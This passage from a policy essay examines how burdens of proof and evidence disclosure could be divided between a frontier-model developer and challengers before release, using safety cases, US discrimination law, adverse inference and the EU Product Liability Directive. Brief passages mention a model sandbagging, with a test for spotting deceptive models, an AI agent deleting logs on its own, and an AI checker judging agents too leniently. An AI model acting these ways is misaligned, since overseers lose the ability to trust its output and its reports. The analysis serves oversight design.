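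Safety engineers call a safety case "paper safety" when it only confirms what its authors already believed. Feakins and colleagues warn that the focus on deployment could cause the same failure in safety cases for frontier AI. They connect this to an objection by Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Greenblatt later gathered evidence himself as the Redwood researcher on METR's team at OpenAI.

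Defenders can reply that Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method, but with shorter documents, written by people who knew the aircraft, and a new name, "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues argue that a proper safety case collects evidence about risks throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants. They also reject Bowen and co-authors' suggestion that testing can stop once a developer has one convincing argument, because in military practice the assessment continues until a system goes out of service.

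Another reply is that a one-sided document is easier to attack than no document. Barrett and colleagues could find the unsupported premise in DeepMind's safety case only because DeepMind had written its reasoning down. Court briefs are also one-sided, and people accept this because the other side files one too.

This last comparison seems right, but it supports safety cases only where somebody is paid to answer them. Clymer and colleagues proposed that a second team write a risk case, arguing that the system is dangerous, for the decision-maker to read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, noting that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. But risk cases might still be useful alongside safety cases, even if they were rejected as a replacement.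 The harder problem is giving the second team enough access, time and independence to write a good risk case.

### The costs of discovery

Developers have good reason not to want court-style discovery before every release, because it is slow. Mrs Catrett's suit took almost two years to reach its first ruling, by which time a frontier model would probably be obsolete. METR's investigators needed 28 days from agreement to publication, slightly less time than a party normally gets to answer a single document request. They could work that quickly because OpenAI cooperated and nobody had to argue before a judge about each file.

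Discovery can also be very expensive. In a 2010 survey of large US companies, those whose major cases went to trial had produced an average of about 4.98 million pages in discovery, of which about 4,800, or roughly one in a thousand, became trial exhibits. Ordinary lawsuits cost far less. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, found in 2009 that the median cost of a case with some discovery, including lawyers, was $15,000 for plaintiffs and $20,000 for defendants. A dispute over a frontier model would be among the expensive cases.

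The tools can also be abused. A rival could pose as a worried challenger to look at a competitor's training methods, or delay a launch by sending request after request. The rival would profit from every week of delay, even if it found nothing. Brennan's worry that defendants would use summary judgment to harass plaintiffs applies equally to plaintiffs' use of discovery against defendants.

Some of the burden of gathering evidence can fall on third parties. In the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. The users had not agreed to have their conversations used in a lawsuit. Testing records for Model M might contain less private material, but investigating how people use the model after release would raise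 the same privacy problem.

The most serious objection is that some of the evidence is dangerous. A full record of the novice trial for Model M could include the best weapons advice the model gave. Stolen weights would let somebody run the model without its safeguards. Even a precise description of how testers got past a safeguard can help an attacker. A sensible system would therefore not give this material to people just because they filed a complaint.

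Courts have long dealt with milder versions of this problem. A judge can issue a protective order that lets only the other side's lawyers and experts read a trade secret, or makes them inspect source code on a computer with no internet connection. For Model M, a cleared expert could read the trial results in a secure room and report whether they support the developer's claim, without taking any of the biological details out of the room. This would still carry some risk, and few experts may have both the clearance and the skill. A protective order limits who sees the evidence, but the party that holds it must still produce it.

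## Rules that divide the burden between developer and challenger

A law can place the burden of persuasion on one party while the burden of production moves back and forth as each side answers the other. US courts have handled job discrimination cases this way for more than 50 years, and the European Union is about to apply a related rule to defective software. Both rules deal with disputes in which one side holds most of the evidence, as the developer does when an outsider challenges Model M.

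### Shifting the burden of production

Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in a general layoff. He blamed racism and joined a protest that used stalled cars to block the roads to the company's plant. When the company later advertised for mechanics, Green applied, but it rejected him and cited the illegal protest. Employers rarely write down that they rejected someone because of race, so Green had little direct evidence of the company's motive.

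In the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the justices set out a sequence for such cases:

1. The employee makes a prima facie case. He shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied for an open job and was qualified for it, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer must give a legitimate reason for rejecting him.
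3. The employee gets a chance to show that this reason was a pretext. Green could do so, for example, by showing that the company had hired or kept white workers who took part in similar illegal protests.

Green lost when the case went back to the trial court.

In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the employer at the second step only has to produce evidence of a legitimate reason for its decision, while the burden of persuasion stays with the employee throughout. A state agency had dismissed Joyce Burdine while keeping a man in her division. The agency's executive director testified that the three people he dismissed did not work well together. An appeals court wanted the agency to prove its reason by a preponderance of the evidence, but the Supreme Court rejected that standard. Under *Rule 301* of the Federal Rules of Evidence, most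 presumptions in civil cases likewise shift only the burden of producing evidence.

An employer that stays silent at the second step loses if the judge or jury believes the employee's evidence. The employer can use the *Celotex* argument to point out that the employee has no evidence for part of the prima facie case, or no evidence of pretext. But once the employee has made the prima facie case, the employer cannot answer it by pointing out that nobody has proved discrimination.

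A similar rule for Model M would leave the burden of persuasion on the challenger without requiring it to prove danger before seeing the developer's evidence. The challenger might show that the developer's previous model came close to the red line for biological weapons, that Model M does better on public biology tests, and that the developer has published no trial with novices. This would rule out the most innocent explanation for the missing trial, that the model is obviously too weak to need one, though it would not prove that Model M is dangerous. The developer would then have to produce its results or lose. If it produced them, the challenger would have to persuade the decision-maker that they were wrong or inadequate.

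Justice Clarence Thomas (2025), dissenting from the US Supreme Court's refusal to hear *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, listed more than a dozen opinions in which judges had criticised the framework, many of them for causing confusion. The Court designed it for trials before a judge, but lower courts now use it mostly at summary judgment, where an employee needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in his favour. Ronald Hittle, a fire chief in California, lost his job after attending a religious leadership event on city time. He lost his suit because the courts found he had not shown that the city's reasons were a pretext, but Thomas thought his evidence of discrimination was probably enough for a trial.

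The Court has so far left the framework in place. In June 2025 it assumed, without deciding, that the framework applies at summary judgment, according to the law firm Constangy's *Justice Thomas continues to ask litigants to challenge McDonnell Douglas standard*. In January 2026 it turned down another challenge, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation, a legal group that opposes the framework. A review of AI models could go wrong in the way Thomas describes if reviewers asked only whether the challenger had refuted the developer's latest answer, and not whether the model was safe enough.

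### When evidence is missing

A sequence like this works badly if a party can hide or destroy the evidence it must produce. The traditional remedy is the adverse inference, an assumption that the missing evidence would have hurt the party responsible for its absence. *The Adverse Inference Instruction After Revised Rule 37(e)*, by Scheindlin and Orr, quotes a description of it as "the oldest and most venerable remedy" for destroyed evidence. In the 1722 English case *Armory v. Delamirie*, a chimney sweep's boy had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stones and refused to return them. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel, they should value it as one of the finest quality.

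Modern federal courts are more cautious with electronic records. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in *Judicature*, explains the rule of the same name, which took effect in December 2015. The rule applies if a party should have kept information for a lawsuit but failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", such as letting the jury hear about the loss. The judge can presume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the party acted "with the intent to deprive another party of the information's use", as quoted in *Amended Rule 37(e)*.

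Several appeals courts had allowed the inference when a party was merely careless. The rule-makers rejected this because carelessly lost information could have helped either side.

The formula for test results shows why intent matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Model M is dangerous, and its developer has destroyed the records of the novice trial. If developers of dangerous models destroy such records half the time and developers of safe ones 5% of the time, the probability of danger rises to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05), or 71%. If the records were instead lost to an accidental fault that is equally likely for dangerous and safe models, the probability stays at 20%. When an AI agent deletes logs on its own, the developer may not have intended the loss. If so, a judge could order only the milder measures, and only if the developer had failed to take reasonable steps to protect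 the logs.

A refusal to hand over a record is harder to interpret, because a developer with a safe model may also want to protect its secrets. If developers of dangerous models refuse 80% of the time and developers of safe ones 40% of the time, a refusal raises the probability of danger only from 20% to 33%. Suppose the challenger carries the burden of persuasion under a preponderance standard, and the withheld record would have raised the probability to 90%. The developer would lose if it disclosed the record and win if it refused. Relying only on these probabilities can therefore reward concealment. To prevent this, a rule has to set a fixed consequence for refusing.

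### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains such a rule. It replaces a 1985 product liability directive and covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old directive still applies to earlier products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with the new one.

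The new directive counts software as a product, and its recitals give AI systems as an example. It exempts free and open-source software only when developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gave away the weights of Model M as part of its business would therefore probably be covered.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people have a right to expect, or than the law requires. Under Article 10, the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence "to support the plausibility of the claim" can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which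 would help a claimant who received a million pages of transcripts. Defendants can get evidence from claimants too, if they show that they need it.

If the defendant does not disclose what Article 9 requires, the court must presume that the product is defective. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Even after full disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulties in proving them, for example because of technical complexity. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but the articles do not specify how convincing the rebuttal must be.

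Suppose a novice uses Model M to make a biological weapon, and someone injured in the attack sues the developer. The attacker's saved conversations with Model M might make the claim plausible. The court could then order the developer to disclose its novice trial, and would presume that Model M was defective if the developer refused. The attacker's crime would not reduce the developer's liability if a defect in Model M had also caused the injury. The developer could still escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may remove that defence for some products. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof for dangers that nobody had listed in advance.

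The directive does not help anyone before release, because a claim requires damage to have already happened. It also covers only injuries to people and certain losses of property and data. But a law on releases could copy how Articles 9 and 10 work together. Under them, a modest showing by one side obliges the other to disclose evidence, and a refusal has a known consequence.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. According to a text from the Council of the European Union, it would have set rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over damage caused by AI. Unlike a product liability claimant, the victim would have had to show that somebody was at fault. People could have asked a court for evidence about a high-risk AI system even before they sued, and the court would have presumed a breach of duty if the defendant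 refused to comply with an order to disclose it.

The Commission dropped the proposal in early 2025, officially because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among those who had to approve the law. It was also trying to cut regulation to make European companies more competitive, and Axel Voss, the parliamentarian in charge of the proposal, accused it of giving in to industry. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) still find the proposal's definition of a duty of care useful. The withdrawal matters less for Model M than for AI used in hiring or lending. As Kierans and colleagues explain, EU law classifies AI as high-risk mainly by its intended use, so the disclosure rule might not have covered a general-purpose model.

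### An illustrative sequence for Model M

The following sequence combines parts of the rules above, with made-up deadlines, to show how a divided burden could work before a release. No law or bill contains this sequence. The developer carries the burden of persuasion throughout, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the government to justify its emergency orders.

| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do | What happens if they don't |
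|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Developer | File the safety case and all test records | The clock does not start, and Model M stays unreleased |
| Day 30 | Challenger | Identify a specific gap in the evidence for an essential element | The objection lapses, and the neutral body decides on the developer's file |
| Day 44 | Developer | Fill the gap or show that it doesn't exist | The body presumes that the element has no support and refuses release |
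| Day 65 | Neutral body | Decide, with written reasons | The developer may offer Model M only to vetted organisations, on its own servers, until the body decides |

At the filing stage, the developer's main evidence is a trial with 40 novices. Half used Model M and half had only the internet, and experts who scored their plans found no real difference. The file must also include tests that the developer abandoned or did not like. The developer must file whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so it gains nothing at this stage by pointing out that nobody has evidence of danger. If a required record is missing, the challenger can point this out and the body will treat the file as incomplete, much as Frances Kelsey did with the thalidomide application.

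Outside testers now depend on a developer's goodwill for access. At the challenge stage, the neutral body would pay at least one independent team to examine each file and give it access to a version of Model M that does not refuse requests. Suppose the team reads the trial's transcripts and finds that Model M refused a third of the novices' questions. The trial may have measured the model's refusals instead of its knowledge, and the file contains no trial without refusals.

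Because the developer has to prove the element, it is enough for the team to identify the missing evidence, as it has done, without showing that Model M is dangerous.

The developer could answer the challenge by producing a trial in which Model M did not refuse. It could also stop relying on inability and argue that its safeguards are strong enough. It would then need evidence about the safeguards, and the challenger would get another 14 days to examine that evidence. If the developer needed to run a new trial, it could ask to pause the deadline and hold off deploying Model M in the meantime.

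Replying that the challenger has no evidence of harm would not help the developer. But if the transcripts contained only two refusals, the developer could defeat the objection by pointing out that it had no factual basis.

Some gaps require more inventive evidence. If the team objected that Model M might be underperforming on purpose, the developer could adapt a test that Wasil and colleagues describe for deceptive models. Someone else would prepare perhaps 100 models that behave identically in the chosen situations. An unknown number would be deceptive, and the developer would have to identify them by examining the models' internal workings. Success would show that the developer's tools could detect at least some deception, though it would not prove that Model M was honest.

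Suppose the harm from releasing a dangerous model is 100 times the loss from blocking a safe one, so the developer must show that the probability of danger is below about 1%. For Model M, that probability started at 20%. The first trial would have caught only half of dangerous models because of the refusals, and the new one would catch 90%. If the trials are independent, a dangerous model passes both with a probability of 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. Assuming that safe models always pass, the probability that Model M is dangerous is now 1.2%, which is still above the threshold.

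The developer narrowly loses. It could return with a third independent test that catches half of dangerous models, which would lower the probability to 0.6%. If the challenger instead had to persuade the body that Model M was more likely than not dangerous, the developer would have won easily after the first trial. The same exchange of evidence can therefore work under either a strict or a lenient law.

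An absence of evidence now carries more weight than it did at the start. If a capable team with full access spent 30 days looking for other problems and found none, the developer can fairly cite that as evidence.

### Objections to the sequence

A rival or a campaigner could file empty challenges. The requirement to name a specific gap should stop most of them, as a similar threshold does in nuclear licensing, and the body could bar anyone who repeatedly files baseless objections. Because challengers see the file first, the usual complaint about such thresholds, that outsiders cannot be specific about records they have not seen, is much weaker here. This seems an adequate reply, although a strict official could still reject good objections for being badly written.

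Delay is a more serious drawback. Let *B* be the loss from keeping a safe model off the market for a year, so that a 65-day delay loses about 0.18*B*. Suppose releasing a dangerous model does 100*B* of harm, and the review stops half of all dangerous models. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, the review prevents an average of 50*pB* of harm per model and loses an average of 0.18(1 − *p*)*B* through delay. The review is therefore worthwhile if more than about one model in 280 is dangerous. The share could easily be lower among models well below every red line, and a law should exempt them or give them a much shorter review. Developers can also reduce the wait by filing records while they are still testing. But no procedure can stop a rival outside the law's reach from releasing an equivalent model in the meantime, in which case the delay prevents less harm.

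**Trade secrets** are easier to deal with. The body can use the same protections as a court's protective order and exclude anyone who works for a competitor. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let developers redact trade secrets from their public reports, but not from what licensed verifiers see, according to Rep. Trahan's office. A reviewer who later joins a rival would still know the developer's training methods, so the body would also need to require a waiting period before such moves.

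Developers may also worry that complete records will help people sue them. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation reduces responsible developers' liability because it lets them show that they took care. That is a good answer for careful developers, but it won't reassure one whose records show that it ignored a warning.

No reply to the concern about **hazardous information** is fully adequate. Restricting the novice trial's records to cleared experts would help, and the body could hold a sealed copy so that the developer could delete its own without losing evidence. But a challenger's objection may itself be dangerous, because writing that the developer never tested a particular route to a weapon tells every reader about that route. The body would have to keep some objections, answers and reasons secret, and the public would then have to trust a small group it could not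 check. The adverse inference also becomes unfair if a developer withholds a record because handing it over would be reckless. The law would have to specify a safe way to hand over such records and penalise only developers that refuse to use it.

The shortage of qualified reviewers may be the hardest problem. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months and covered one kind of risk. Twenty full-time reviewers could do 60 reviews of that size a year, enough for only 12 frontier models if each needed five. Few people understand both biological weapons and language models, and many of those who do already work for developers.

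Higher pay would attract some reviewers, and the FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract specialised parts of an assessment. It would also have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the supply of verifiers and their independence from the industry. These steps are sensible, but reporting on the supply would not train new reviewers. AI systems could do much of the reading, though METR found that one judged the agents it was checking too leniently. Until there are enough reviewers, the body will often miss its deadline, and many models will enter limited use without a decision. Changing the default would not solve this, because withholding every model whose review is late would delay safe ones, while releasing them all could let dangerous ones reach the public without a review.
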